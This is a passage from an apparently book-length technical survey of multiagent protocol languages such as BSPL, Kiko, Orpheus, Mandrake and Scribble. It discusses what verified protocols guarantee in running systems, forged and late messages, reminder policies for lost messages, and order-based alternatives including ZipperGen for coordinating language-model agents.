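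A type checker, which examines a program before it runs, could catch this mistake, but none of the three tools has one for protocols. Chopra and colleagues propose a type system that would also reject a decision maker that tries to send both *Accept* and *Reject*. They suggest looking at dependent types, which let a type describe conditions on a value as well as its kind, as in the programming language Idris.

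Argus also makes mistakes harder to find because its adapter silently drops illegal messages, both outgoing and incoming. Christie and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the adapter report these messages to the agent, which could then trust the sender of a bad message less. Peach, a later programming model from the same group, reports a failed attempt to the agent's code.

Argus also creates work when the protocol changes, because the programmer must either edit the generated plans by hand or generate new ones and move the finished code into them.

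Many of these mistakes cause the agent to send nothing, which never violates the protocol. The other agents cannot tell a buyer whose plan never matches from one that is still considering the price.

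## What a verified protocol guarantees about the running system

BSPL's adapter loads the same protocol that the verifier checked, which avoids the separate step of coding the verified model. In many software projects, engineers verify a model of the design and programmers then write the code separately, so the code may not match the model.

The verifier's result is about the protocol, but a shop owner wants to know something about the running system, for example that no purchase will ever have two prices. That conclusion follows only if several other conditions also hold.

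| What must hold | Status for Kiko |
|---|---|
| The protocol is safe and live | A verifier checks this. Its method has a sketched proof, but its code has none |
| The adapter's rules allow only what the protocol allows | Proved (Theorem 1 in the Kiko paper) |
| The adapter's rules allow everything the protocol allows | Proved, if all sent messages arrive (Theorem 3) |
| The adapter's code follows its rules | Assumed |
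| Every agent uses a correct adapter and the same version of the protocol | Assumed |
| The decision logic serves its principal | Left to the programmer |

Chopra and colleagues don't claim the last of these. They write that developers may still want to verify or test an agent's internal logic.

### Kiko's two theorems

Christie and colleagues describe a running system by the steps that can change it. Its state is the collection of all the agents' local states, and each agent also has an inbox and an outbox. There are three kinds of step:

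- **Decide:** the adapter checks the messages that the decision logic has completed, records them and puts them in the outbox.
- **Transmit:** the network copies a message from an outbox to the receiver's inbox. If the network loses a message, this step never happens.
- **Receive:** the adapter checks a message from the inbox and records it.

Theorem 1, which the paper calls correctness, is that every state the system can reach matches an enactment the protocol allows. A state matches an enactment if each agent's records contain the messages its role has sent and received in that enactment.

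The idea of the proof is to follow the system one step at a time. At the start all records are empty, which matches the enactment in which nothing has happened. Now suppose that the system matches some enactment, and consider what each kind of step does:

- Transmit changes no records, so the match still holds.
- Receive adds one message that another agent has sent. BSPL lets a role receive a sent message at any time, so the protocol allows this too.
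- Decide may add several messages at once, while BSPL's definition adds them one by one. Suppose Buyer accepts the hat and rejects the bat in one set. Both messages were enabled beforehand, and the adapter has checked that neither contains a value that the other marks as `out` or `nil`. Sending one therefore leaves the other enabled, and the protocol allows them in either order.

Every step takes the running system from one allowed state to another, so it never reaches a forbidden one. Computer scientists call this kind of match between two systems a simulation.

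Theorem 1 holds however the decision logic chooses, as long as the logic only fills in the blanks of enabled messages. It therefore applies both to a buyer with a fixed price limit and to one that asks a language model.

An adapter that blocked every message would also satisfy Theorem 1. Theorem 3, completeness, rules this out. For any enactment that the protocol allows, a programmer could write decision makers that produce it, as long as all sent messages arrive. The agents can follow the enactment as a script, each sending its next message once it has recorded everything it had recorded at that point in the enactment. The adapter offers every message whose conditions hold, so the script never gets stuck. Christie and colleagues point out that a particular implementation may still produce only some enactments. For example, a buyer whose code rejects every quote will never buy anything.

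The condition that messages arrive doesn't ensure that they enter the records. As an earlier section explained, Kiko's published check refuses a *Quote* that arrives after the *Rescind* that withdraws it. The agent can usually reach the same records through another order of arrival, but not always. Suppose *Quote* also sets a warranty, *Rescind* doesn't repeat it, and Buyer has a message *AskWarranty* with `in price` and `nil warranty`. Under Singh's rules, Buyer can receive the *Rescind*, ask about the warranty, and then receive the late *Quote*. In Kiko, no order of events leads to those records. If the *Quote* comes first, Buyer knows the warranty and can't ask about it, and if the *Rescind* comes first, the adapter refuses the *Quote*. So Theorem 3 needs either a more lenient check or a narrower definition of the enactments it covers.

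### What carries over to the running system

If a protocol is safe, the running system is too. No enactment of a safe protocol gives a parameter two values, and the system's state matches an enactment after every step, so the agents' records never contain two values for the same parameter. For the same reason, if the protocol meets a requirement that forbids something, such as shipping before payment, the system meets it too.

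Liveness doesn't carry over in this way, because it means only that the agents *can* finish. Singh and Chopra's *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a buyer that demands delivery before payment and a seller that demands payment before delivery. Both comply with a protocol that allows either order, but together they wait forever. The Kiko buyer in the previous section that pays at 17:00 for goods that have arrived would get stuck the same way with a seller that demands payment first. This would happen even though both adapters worked correctly and the protocol had been correctly verified as live.

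Singh and Chopra observe that a protocol requiring prepayment avoids this deadlock, since a buyer that won't pay until delivery doesn't fit its role. A protocol that allows agents more freedom therefore gives less assurance that independently written agents will complete the interaction.

Some requirements have two parts. Mambo's example protocol has the requirement that a seller who has been paid "either delivers or refunds, but not both". If the verifier confirms this for every enactment, the seller will never do both in the running system, but whether the seller does either depends on its agent.

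Theorem 1 also holds for a faulty protocol, which the adapters then carry out faithfully. In the unsafe version of Flexible Purchase, both *Shipment* and *Payment* create the value `paid`. If the two messages cross, each adapter already has a value for `paid` and refuses the incoming message. Seller never records the payment and Buyer never records the shipment, so each will think the other has not done its part, though both have.

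### Protocols that pass and are still wrong

A protocol can also pass both checks and leave an important question open. In Purchase with *Rescind*, as an earlier section mentioned, a withdrawal and an acceptance can cross in transit. These are the two messages:

```
// withdraw a quote
Seller -> Buyer: Rescind[in ID key, in item, in price, out rescinded]
// accept a quote, unless a withdrawal has arrived
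Buyer -> Seller: Buy[in ID key, in item, in price, nil rescinded, out done]
```

Seller has quoted €5 for a bat, and Buyer has received the quote. Seller knows the ID, item and price but not `rescinded`, so it may legally send *Rescind*. Until *Rescind* arrives, Buyer knows the same three values but not `done` or `rescinded`, so it may legally send *Buy*.

When the two messages arrive, neither contradicts the receiver's records, so both adapters accept them. Both agents now hold the same messages. The bat costs €5, Buyer has accepted, and Seller has withdrawn. The enactment is safe because no parameter has two values, and complete because every public parameter has one.

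The rules don't determine whether there has been a sale, and the agents can't settle it by agreeing that the earlier message wins. Buyer sent *Buy* before receiving *Rescind*, and Seller sent *Rescind* before receiving *Buy*, so each sees its own message as the earlier one.

One repair is to let a single role decide. Suppose *Buy* also creates an address, as in an earlier version of Purchase. The designer can then add a confirmation from Seller:

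```
Seller -> Buyer: Rescind[in ID key, in item, in price, nil sale, out rescinded]
Seller -> Buyer: Confirm[in ID key, in address, nil rescinded, out sale]
```

A sale now exists only if `sale` has a value. Seller is the sender of both the confirmation and *Rescind*, so its own adapter ensures that it sends only one of them. If *Buy* and *Rescind* cross, Seller can no longer confirm and there is no sale. This adds a message, which Buyer has to wait for before it knows whether it has bought the bat.

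In the repaired NetBill, as the previous section noted, a rejected purchase completes only if the merchant ships anyway and the customer pays. Working backwards through the message list shows why:

1. A purchase is complete only when `done` has a value, and only *receipt* creates it.
2. *Receipt* needs `cc`, which only *epo*, the payment order, creates.
3. *Epo* needs `shipped`, which only *goods* creates.
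4. *Goods* needs only the ID and the item, so the merchant may send it even after a rejection.

The protocol still passes both checks, because the merchant can always ship, the customer can always pay, and only *receipt* creates `done`. But an operator who treats open purchases as faults gets an alarm each time a customer declines.

A designer could find this by asking Mambo whether some enactment satisfies `reject and no epo`. None does in the published repair, but at least one does in the alternative from the previous section, where *reject* still creates `done` and prevents payment. The designer has to think of the query, though. Kiko's theorems don't help here, because they guarantee only that the system will follow its protocol.

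### From the rules to the code

Kiko's proofs apply to its printed rules, which the adapter, ordinary Python code, can't follow exactly. The printed definition of an enabled message requires the value of each `in` parameter to come from an earlier message that also marks it `in`. *RFQ* marks the item as `out`, so under this definition Seller could never send a quote. The rule for checking a set compares each message with every message in the set, including itself, so a single *Buy* would clash with itself over `done`.

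These are slips of notation that a reader corrects almost without noticing, as the programmers evidently did. Still, the only assurance that the code follows the corrected rules is the programmers' care and whatever tests they ran. The Orpheus paper gives rules of the same kind and states no theorems about them.

The code must satisfy some of the proofs' assumptions. Suppose a programmer sets `buy["price"]` to 1 before accepting a quote of €5. Kiko's full check compares the price with the quote and blocks the message. The shorter check from the previous section looks only for conflicts within the set, so it would let the message through. The proof that the shorter check is enough relies on a definition of decision makers that rules out changing values the adapter has filled in. An adapter that uses the shorter check must therefore make those fields read-only. It must also be the agent's only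 way to send messages, but Python doesn't stop a function from opening its own network connection.

Other researchers have closed this gap by writing the rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. McCarthy's *Static Analyses of Cryptographic Protocols* formalises all of its work in Coq and generates the implementations automatically from the formal theory. Users of this code must still trust the generator and the compiler, but no longer the programmer's reading of the rules. Li used Rocq, as Coq is now called, to study the prior question of whether separate programs can implement a given protocol at all.

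The adapter and the code around it may also involve several languages. Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2025) note in *Symbolic Parallel Composition for Multi-language Protocol Verification* that implementations of security protocols often combine languages, while verification techniques typically assume a single one. A Python buyer built with Kiko and a Jason seller built with Orpheus would pose the same problem.

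### Agents that don't use a correct adapter

Theorem 1 covers a system in which every agent follows Kiko's rules for the same protocol. In an open market, another company may write its agent by hand, and that agent may not follow those rules. In *Evaluating the Benefits of Orpheus for Iterative and Incremental Development in MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio describe a hand-coded seller that, like the one in the earlier section, discards a payment that arrives before it has processed the acceptance. Verifying the protocol again would not reveal this fault, which is in the seller's code and not in anything the buyer did.

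Two agents can also use different versions of a protocol. If the merchant loads the flexible NetBill and the customer still has the old one, the merchant may ship before the customer accepts. Its *goods* message then lacks the field `outcome`, which the customer's adapter expects. Kiko assumes that the agents share a configuration and leaves open how they come to share it.

An agent may also break the rules on purpose. On receipt, Kiko checks that a message names this agent as its receiver and fits the agent's records. A message fits if its `in` values agree with the known values and its `out` parameters do not have values yet. The table applies this check to a Seller with a Kiko adapter and a Buyer that can send any message. Seller has quoted €5 for purchase 1 and has no record of purchase 7.

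| What Buyer sends | Seller's adapter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Buy* for purchase 1 at €1 | Refuses | Seller knows that the price is €5 |
| *Buy* and then *Reject* for purchase 1 | Refuses whichever arrives second | `done` already has a value |
| *Buy* for purchase 7 at €1, with no request or quote | Accepts | Seller has no messages for purchase 7 to compare it with |
| *Buy* for purchase 1, after *Rescind* has reached Buyer | Accepts | The check ignores `nil`, and Seller can't tell when *Rescind* arrived |

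The forged purchase 7 is the most dangerous case. Once Seller's adapter accepts the message, its records contain a price that Seller never set. If the protocol includes *Deliver*, and Seller has the item and the address, the adapter offers *Deliver* to the decision logic. A decision maker that fills in every *Deliver* would then ship the bat for €1.

Seller has enough information to catch this, because only Seller creates prices in Purchase, so a price it never sent must be false. The adapter could refuse unfamiliar values for parameters that only its own agent can create, and it could identify those parameters from the protocol. It can't refuse all unfamiliar values, since an honest payment may arrive before the request it belongs to. The published rules of Kiko and Orpheus don't include the narrower test, so the programmer should have the decision logic check for Seller's own *Quote* before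 shipping.

No improvement to the check would catch the late *Buy*, because an honest Buyer whose message crosses with *Rescind* leaves exactly the same messages in Seller's records as a dishonest one who read the withdrawal and bought anyway. An adapter that refused the dishonest message would also refuse the honest one. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* states the general principle that whether a message is correct depends only on the sender's own history, and that receiving a correctly sent message is always correct. The receiver usually can't see the sender's history, so it can detect only violations that contradict its own history.

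In Orpheus, Baldoni and colleagues use a looser receive check that only compares values. It accepts a late *Quote* that Kiko's check refuses, because the price matches the one in *Rescind*. But it also misses some double answers. In NetBill, *accept* and *reject* both create `decision`, so if a customer sends both with the same value for `decision`, both pass the check. Kiko's adapter would refuse the second answer.

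Both designs also trust the sender's name on each message. They assume that the network delivers only messages that agents have sent and never corrupts them. UDP, which Kiko uses, doesn't verify who sent a message. An agent on the open internet therefore needs signatures or an authenticated connection to prevent a stranger from rejecting quotes in Buyer's name.

### Checking the agents themselves

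Developers have three main ways to examine what the protocol leaves out.

| Method | What it covers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking an agent's program | Every behavior of the program within chosen limits | Agents whose code is secret, and requirements nobody stated | Long searches, which the developer must repeat after each change |
| Monitoring at run time | Real runs of any agent, in any language | Runs that have not happened, and events the monitor can't see | Extra messages or shared logs, and it finds some faults only after the harm |
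| Testing | The cases that the tester chose | All other cases | The tester's time |

A model checker runs a program through all its possible behaviors and reports any that break a stated property. Agent JPF, which builds on NASA's Java PathFinder, does this for goal-directed agents. Protocols make this easier because the checker doesn't need the other agents' code. Instead, the checker can let the other roles send any message the protocol allows, at any time, and Theorem 1 ensures that this includes everything compliant agents could do.

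The decision maker in the previous section was meant to buy from the cheapest shop but bought three bats. A developer could state the property that Buyer never accepts two quotes for the same item. The checker would need only two quotes to find a counterexample, because the code accepts each quote as it arrives.

Proving that the corrected version is right takes more work. The protocol verifier can ignore prices, but this program compares them, so the checker must try different prices. Three quotes with different prices can arrive in 6 orders, and ten can arrive in 3,628,800. A decision maker that consults a language model has too many possible behaviors to search, although its adapter still restricts which messages it can send.

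A principal also can't model-check a competitor's agent. Singh and Chopra make this point about whether agents keep their promises. Proving that they always do requires each agent's specification, so in an open system an observer can only verify compliance in particular runs.

A monitor checks particular runs. An adapter already monitors its own agent and stops illegal messages before they leave, but it can check other agents' behavior only from its own records. A monitor that collected both agents' logs could catch the *Buy* that Buyer sent after reading *Rescind*, provided that the logs recorded the order of events and Buyer didn't falsify its log. But the principals would have to hand their logs to a shared service, the kind of central component that BSPL's designers wanted to avoid.

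Designers can instead write the protocol so that each role sees the evidence it needs. Singh and Chopra call a protocol transparent if every role can verify whether the others have kept their promises to it. In the Kiko example with a bank, Buyer asks the bank for a transfer, and the bank sends Seller the payment with a transaction number, `txinfo`. Seller never sees Buyer's request, so it can't tell whether the bank has made up the number. The designer could add a message in which Buyer also sends `txinfo` to Seller. If the two numbers differ, Seller's adapter refuses whichever message arrives second, and Seller at least has grounds to ask why. This adds one message per purchase, and Seller learns something that Buyer might have preferred to share only with the bank.

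No monitor can detect that a missing message will never arrive. Singh and Chopra note that a promise can be known to be broken only if it has a deadline.

Testing takes the least effort of the methods, and an adapter removes some of the difficulty described in the earlier section on hand-coded agents. In Flexible Purchase the six events can occur in 12 orders, and a tester of a hand-coded Seller has to consider all of them. With an adapter, Seller's decision logic works from a set of recorded messages. Seller can have recorded seven combinations of *Request*, *Payment* and *Shipment*, including none of them but excluding *Shipment* alone, which is impossible. *Shipment* is available in three of these, when Seller has recorded only the request, only the payment, or both. Three tests therefore cover every situation in which this Seller has to decide whether to ship, apart from differences in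 the values and in when the code runs. Baldoni and colleagues expect Orpheus to reduce the burden of testing in this way, but they don't measure it.

Developers can also test the adapter. Kiko and Orpheus implement the same language, so a developer could give both the same protocol and the same messages in many random orders, then compare which messages each one records and offers. This requires no proof and no access to anyone's decision logic. If the code follows the published rules, their results will differ the first time a *Quote* arrives after its *Rescind*.

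## Handling lost messages and agents that do not act

An adapter stops its agent from sending illegal messages, but it can't make the agent send a legal one or make the network deliver it. A live protocol therefore guarantees only that the agents can always finish, and in a running system they might not finish.

In Flexible Purchase, Buyer requests an item, Seller ships it and Buyer pays. In one example, Seller has shipped a jar of jam and has received no payment a week later. Chopra and colleagues point out that Buyer may have sent a payment that the network delayed, or may never have sent one. Seller can't tell which, because its local state is the same in both cases.

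### What reliable transport can repair

Developers usually rely on TCP to handle lost messages. The receiving computer acknowledges the data it gets, and the sending computer resends anything unacknowledged. But the computer's networking software sends the acknowledgement, not the agent. *Mandrake* (Christie, Chopra and Singh, 2022) calls such acknowledgements "basically meaningless" because they cover only transmission. Buyer's computer could acknowledge *Shipment*, and Buyer's agent could then crash before recording it.

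| Why Seller has no payment | Does TCP help? | Does a reminder help? |
|---|---|---|
| The network dropped a message | Yes, usually within seconds | Yes, if Buyer's agent responds to it |
| Buyer's agent crashed before recording *Shipment* | No | Yes, once the agent is running again |
| Buyer's decision logic overlooked the payment | No | Perhaps |
| Buyer doesn't want to pay | No | Probably not |

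Seller needs some way to follow up in every row, whatever the network does. Under the end-to-end argument, a principle of network design from the 1980s, a guarantee in the network is redundant if the programs at the two ends must check for the failure anyway. Christie and colleagues add that the guarantee can do harm. TCP holds back later data on a connection until it has recovered the earlier data. In Flexible Purchase, Seller may ship as soon as it receives *Payment*, even if *Request* is still missing, but over a single TCP connection Seller wouldn't see the payment until the request had arrived.

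The argument shows that TCP isn't enough, but not that agents can do without it. Chopra and colleagues go further and conclude that reminders between agents make TCP's guarantees unnecessary. However, an agent that sends reminders once a day takes up to a day to recover from a lost packet. TCP also slows down when a network is congested, and Christie and colleagues concede that systems that switch to UDP risk congestion collapse, in which resent messages keep an overloaded network overloaded. They suggest building congestion control into the adapter, possibly identical to TCP's. A developer can also use TCP and reminders together.

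### A daily reminder

Mandrake is a programming model for BSPL agents written in Python. It has a small language for policies that specify what an agent resends, to whom, when, how often and until what event. Chopra and colleagues give this example for Seller:

```
- action: remind Buyer of Shipment until Payment
  when: 0 0 * * *      // at midnight, every day
  max tries: 5
```

The five fields after `when` stand for minute, hour, day, month and weekday, and an asterisk means "every". The policy replaces code that would run on schedule, check every shipment for a payment and send the missing reminders.

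A reminder is itself a message, so the protocol has to allow it. The designer writes `@remind` above *Shipment*, and a tool adds a schema like this one:

```
Seller -> Buyer: ShipmentReminder[in ID key, in item, in status, out rID key]
```

The reminder message repeats everything in *Shipment* and adds a reminder number. This number is a key, so Seller can send several reminders for one purchase. Agents could resend the original message instead, but Christie and colleagues prefer a new one because the receiver can then see that the sender is trying to recover from a problem.

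Suppose Seller ships on Monday at 15:00. The first reminder leaves at midnight that night and the fifth at midnight on Friday. What they achieve depends on what went wrong:

- **The network lost *Shipment*.** The reminder contains the same information, so Buyer now knows that the jam is on its way. But the buyer in an earlier section that pays at 17:00 would still not pay, because its code looks for a message called *Shipment*. It should check whether it knows `status` instead.
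- **The network lost *Payment*.** Buyer already knows `paid`, so its adapter no longer offers *Payment*, and the reminder doesn't change that. Buyer needs a policy of its own that resends the payment message when a reminder arrives. The published example contains only Seller's half.
- **The payment is still on its way.** Buyer gets a reminder that it didn't need.
- **Buyer doesn't want to pay.** Seller sends five reminders and then stops.

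If the network loses 5% of messages at random, Seller can practically rule out random loss after five unanswered reminders. A reminder and its reply both arrive with probability 0.95² ≈ 90%, so all five attempts fail with probability 0.0975⁵, or about 1 in 110,000. The cause could still be a long outage, a crashed agent or a Buyer without a resending policy.

The policy has no minimum wait, so if Seller ships at 23:55, the first reminder goes out five minutes later. The language has an `after` clause that prevents this.

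### Why reminders are harmless

An exact copy of a message adds nothing to the receiver's local state. A *ShipmentReminder* is slightly different because each one has a new `rID`. If *Shipment* has arrived, the reminder adds only its `rID`. None of Buyer's messages includes `rID`, so Buyer may send the same messages as before. If *Shipment* has not arrived, the reminder also adds `status`, which *Shipment* would have added.

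The argument doesn't cover copies sent to a role that would not otherwise receive the information. Such a copy can let the role send messages it could never send before, or block those that mark the information as `out` or `nil`. A designer who adds one should verify the protocol again. Reminders also make repeats more common, so code that acts on every arriving message has to check for them.

### When a policy is missing

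Christie and colleagues use a medical protocol as their main example. Patient sends Doctor a *Complaint*. Doctor either reassures Patient or sends a *Prescription* to Pharmacist, who fills it and tells Patient. They give the agents four policies:

| Agent | Policy |
|---|---|
| Doctor | Send Patient a copy of each prescription |
| Patient | Remind Doctor of the complaint every day at noon, until a reassurance or a copy of the prescription arrives |
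| Patient | After two days, remind Pharmacist of the prescription daily, at most five times, until Pharmacist has filled it |
| Pharmacist | If a reminder arrives for a prescription, tell Patient again that it is filled |

The copy shows Patient that Doctor has acted. It also lets Patient go to Pharmacist without involving Doctor again if the original prescription gets lost. Patient sends the reminders because Patient wants the medicine, and so is the one who will notice if it doesn't come.

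These policies have a gap that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose the network loses both the prescription and the copy, which happens to about one prescription in 400 at 5% loss. Patient keeps reminding Doctor. But Doctor has already prescribed, so the adapter doesn't offer *Prescription* again, and the copying policy runs only when Doctor first sends the prescription. After a week, the records look like this:

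| Agent | Messages in its records |
|---|---|
| Patient | *Complaint*, seven reminders |
| Doctor | *Complaint*, *Prescription*, the copy, seven reminders |
| Pharmacist | none |

No agent has broken a rule, and no log contains an error. To Patient, Doctor seems to be ignoring the complaint, but Doctor has a record of sending a prescription a week ago. A developer can find the fault only by comparing the agents' records and noticing a message that one sent and another never received. The fix is to add a policy that Doctor resends the prescription whenever it receives a reminder of the complaint.

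### What the experiments measured

Christie and colleagues tested Mandrake with this protocol in a virtual machine on a laptop. Patient sent 1,000 complaints, checked for missing answers every second and waited at least a second before resending anything. The test program dropped 1%, 5% or 25% of the messages from some or all of the agents. Each run lasted at most 30 seconds, and the researchers ran each combination five times.

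They compared three approaches. In the first, no agent sent any message again. In the second, Patient reminded Doctor, and Doctor and Pharmacist sent their own messages again when reminded. The third added the copy of the prescription, so that Patient could turn to Pharmacist.

Without a recovery policy, the number of completed treatments fell about as much as the message losses would predict. A treatment needs three messages, so if every agent loses 25% of its messages, only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of treatments should finish. Both recovery policies made up for the losses in every case.

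The copies helped most when only Doctor's messages were unreliable, because Patient could then use the better connection to Pharmacist. The copies also doubled the number of messages Doctor sent when nothing went wrong. Patient sent between 1,000 and 3,000 messages, but the software combined messages for the same receiver, so these took at most 1,080 network packets.

The experiment shows that the policies recover from random loss. Every simulated agent answered every message it received, so the experiment doesn't test the case the end-to-end argument relies on, in which an agent crashes, forgets or refuses. It also doesn't include TCP.

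Christie compared reminders with TCP in an earlier test that used the warehouse protocol and simulated packet loss on a single computer. Merchant created an order of one to four items every five milliseconds. In the setup with reminders, which ran over UDP, Merchant resent its requests every second until Packer reported the item. The other setup used MQTT, a messaging service that is common in networked devices and runs over TCP. UDP with reminders completed more items per second than MQTT at every rate of packet loss. MQTT's throughput was steady up to 20% loss, then dropped sharply, and it completed no items beyond 50%.

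Christie's explanation is that under UDP a lost message about one order doesn't hold up the others. Real networks rarely lose more than a few percent of packets, so the most dramatic results matter little in practice. The simulated losses were also random, whereas real losses often come from congestion, which agents that keep resending every second would worsen.

### Microservices and serverless platforms

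On a serverless platform, a cloud provider runs a developer's functions on demand and starts more copies when there is more work. In *Deserv*, Christie, Chopra and Singh built BSPL agents on one such platform, Amazon's AWS Lambda, which stops any function after 15 minutes. The adapter keeps the local state in a database, so an agent can resume after a crash. If the crash comes after the adapter records a message but before it sends it, the message is in effect lost, and a reminder repairs the loss.

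They tested the warehouse protocol with 1,000 orders, once normally and once with an extra second of work in each decision function.

| | Mean time per order | Orders per second | Most copies of the decision functions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 266.5 s | 1.23 | 2 |
| With the extra second | 267.3 s | 1.21 | 13 |

The platform handled the extra work by running more copies. But an order took about four and a half minutes either way, probably because each agent has only one Checker, the function that compares messages with the local state. Each agent is limited to one because a second copy might approve a conflicting message at the same moment. Christie and colleagues suggest dividing this work by enactment key but haven't tried it. They also write that Deserv performs as well as traditional methods, but the experiment compares Deserv only with itself.

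Because of these delays, Merchant would have sent more than 250 rounds of reminders for an average order under the one-second policy from the earlier warehouse test, even though no messages were lost. Every reminder would also have had to pass through the Checker, making the delays longer.

Microservices are small programs that developers deploy separately and combine into an application. In *Protocol-Based Engineering of Microservices*, Khadse, Christie and colleagues used Kiko to rebuild a sample application written for Dapr, a popular microservices framework. In the application, one camera records cars entering a stretch of highway, another records them leaving, and a car whose average speed was too high gets a fine.

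In the Kiko version, the exit camera's agent decides about a fine when the car leaves. If the entry camera's message arrives later, *Fine* isn't available at the time of the decision, so the driver is never fined. Khadse and colleagues suggest running the decision again when the message arrives. The agent would then have to remember when the car left, because their protocol has no message for that.

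If the entry message never arrives, the Dapr version returns an error when the car exits, but the Kiko version sends nothing. In the Kiko version, a broken entry camera would therefore look the same as a road where nobody speeds. Khadse and colleagues agree that somebody should watch for missing entries, but they argue that the code doesn't belong in the exit camera.

They also write that information protocols remove the need for timeouts. This is true of timeouts that limit how long a program blocks while waiting for a reply, since a Kiko agent never blocks. But an agent still needs a deadline to notice a missing message, and every reminder policy contains one.

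### What the developer still has to decide

A BSPL protocol has no clock, so each principal sets its own deadlines. Seller may regard a payment as late after five days while Buyer assumes it has thirty. The designer can at least make the date visible by adding `out due` to *Shipment*. Deadlines should also allow for legitimate delays. Christie and colleagues note that reminders don't help if Pharmacist is waiting for a supplier, and recommend adding status messages to the protocol for such delays.

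**Giving up** also needs support from the protocol. After the fifth reminder Seller's policy stops, but the purchase stays open, because Flexible Purchase has no message that ends it. A designer could replace `paid` with `closed` on the `parameters` line and add:

```
Seller -> Buyer: Receipt[in ID key, in paid, out closed]
Seller -> Buyer: WriteOff[in ID key, in status, nil paid, out closed]
```

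Seller sends both, so its adapter allows only one. A payment and *WriteOff* may still cross in transit, leaving Seller with money for a debt it has cancelled. The principals have to decide whether to refund it, which is a question of **compensation**, and the protocol needs another message to carry out their decision.

An agent could also give up on its partner and find another, an option that Christie and colleagues leave to future work. If Patient turns to a second doctor, the new treatment has a new ID. The protocol doesn't link the two treatments, so it won't prevent both doctors from prescribing.

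Developers currently write all these policies by hand. In *Tools for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Protocols*, another version of the toolsuite paper, Chopra, Christie and Singh suggest that software could derive some of them from the commitments that messages create, since a commitment shows which messages are worth resending. They add that research has not yet explained how to build highly scalable multiagent systems.

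Storage is one obstacle because, as Khadse and colleagues point out, unfinished enactments stay in an agent's records forever and would eventually leave no room for new ones. In their highway protocol, every car that keeps to the speed limit leaves an unfinished enactment. They propose deleting old enactments automatically after a fixed time, but the sending rule relies on those records. If Seller deletes purchase 1 and a delayed copy of *RFQ*(1, bat) then arrives, Seller no longer knows that it has already quoted a price, and its adapter will let it quote a different one. The agent should therefore keep the IDs of deleted purchases, or wait to delete a purchase until no other agent could still be resending messages about it.

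## Choosing between information-based and order-based specifications

In BSPL, the order of messages follows from what each sender knows. In most other formal protocol languages, the designer specifies which messages may follow which, as seen by an observer of the whole system. Software then derives each agent's part, a step called projection. An early notation of this kind, the message sequence chart, became a telecommunications standard in 1993, long before BSPL.

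The approach appeals to designers, who tend to think of an interaction as a series of steps. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) remark in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* that in practice "one wants simply to write a program and have it run". Projection produces a program for every agent from a single text, and each send in one program has a matching receive in another.

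### One text, one program per agent

Scribble is a protocol language that builds on multiparty session types, which treat a conversation between several programs as a kind of data type. A type checker can stop a programmer from adding a number to a word. In the same way, it can stop a program from sending a payment where the protocol expects a request. For *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, Chopra, Christie and Singh wrote the small purchase in five languages. This is their Scribble version:

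```
global protocol Purchase(role Buyer, role Seller) {
  Request() from Buyer to Seller;
  Offer() from Seller to Buyer;
  choice at Buyer {
    Accept() from Buyer to Seller;
    Deliver() from Seller to Buyer;
    Payment() from Buyer to Seller;
  } or {
    Reject() from Buyer to Seller;
  }
}
```

Scribble's software projects this onto Buyer, who sends *Request*, receives *Offer*, and then either sends *Reject* or sends *Accept*, receives *Deliver* and sends *Payment*. Seller has the matching receives and sends, but Buyer makes the choice, and Seller learns of it when *Accept* or *Reject* arrives.

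A global protocol is implementable if the agents, each following only its own part, together produce exactly the permitted orders and never get stuck. Projection can fail to achieve this, usually because an agent can't tell which branch the others have taken. For example, if a warehouse ships the goods only when Seller tells it to, and Buyer rejects the offer, the warehouse's program would wait for an instruction that never comes. The Scribble version of this purchase by Chopra, Christie and Singh, in *Concurrency and Asynchrony in Protocol Languages*, therefore has Seller send an extra message, *NoShip*, after a rejection. Their BSPL version doesn't need this message, because a BSPL agent never waits for a particular message.

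Other order-based notations differ in what the designer writes and in how much the tools check.

| Notation | What the designer writes | What the designer can check, and when | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribble | Messages in sequence, with choices and repetition | Before running, whether projection works; at compile time or run time, whether an agent departs from its part | Keeps order between each pair of agents |
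| Trace expressions | Formulas that combine messages by sequence, choice and interleaving | Before running, whether the protocol is implementable; at run time, whether the observed messages fit it | Ordered in one version, the designer's choice in another |
| HAPN | A diagram of nested states, with variables | Before running, an animation of the diagram; no projection | Synchronous: a message leaves and arrives in one step |
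| Message sequence charts | A drawing of one run, or a combination of several | Before running, whether the charts are implementable | Usually keeps order between each pair |

Trace expressions show that the word "then" can be ambiguous. Suppose a protocol has W send message *p* to X, then message *q* to Y. Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, who designed one version of the language, distinguish four readings. In the first two, W must send *p* before it sends *q*, or before Y receives *q*. In the other two, X must receive *p* before W sends *q*, or before Y receives *q*. W can guarantee the first two but not the other two, because it never learns when X received *p*.

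### ZipperGen: a workflow that projects without a check

Bollig and colleagues built ZipperGen, a Python system for coordinating agents that use language models. Its language extends message sequence charts. Their introductory example, put here into plainer notation, has four participants:

```
Planner: write a plan and decide whether it needs a review
if Planner decided on a review:
    Planner -> Reviewer: plan
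    Reviewer: assess the plan
    Reviewer -> Orchestrator: critique
otherwise:
    Planner: note that there is no review
Planner -> Executor: plan
Executor: carry out the plan
Executor -> Orchestrator: result
Orchestrator: write a summary from the result and any critique
```

A line without an arrow is a local step, which may be a call to a language model or a tool, or, in Reviewer's case, work done by a person. Every condition and loop has a single owner, here Planner, that makes the decision.

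Planner doesn't wait for the review before it sends the plan to Executor, so Executor may finish before Reviewer has opened the plan. Orchestrator then receives a result and can't tell whether a critique is still coming. Projection solves this by adding control messages. Planner sends its decision to everyone else who takes part in either branch, namely Reviewer and Orchestrator. Orchestrator's program becomes:

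```
receive the decision from Planner
if the decision is "review": receive critique from Reviewer
receive result from Executor
write the summary
```

Bollig and colleagues show with a smaller example that some protocols need such messages. A tosses a coin repeatedly, and B must perform one step per toss until A stops. Only A sees the coin, so A has to tell B each time whether to continue.

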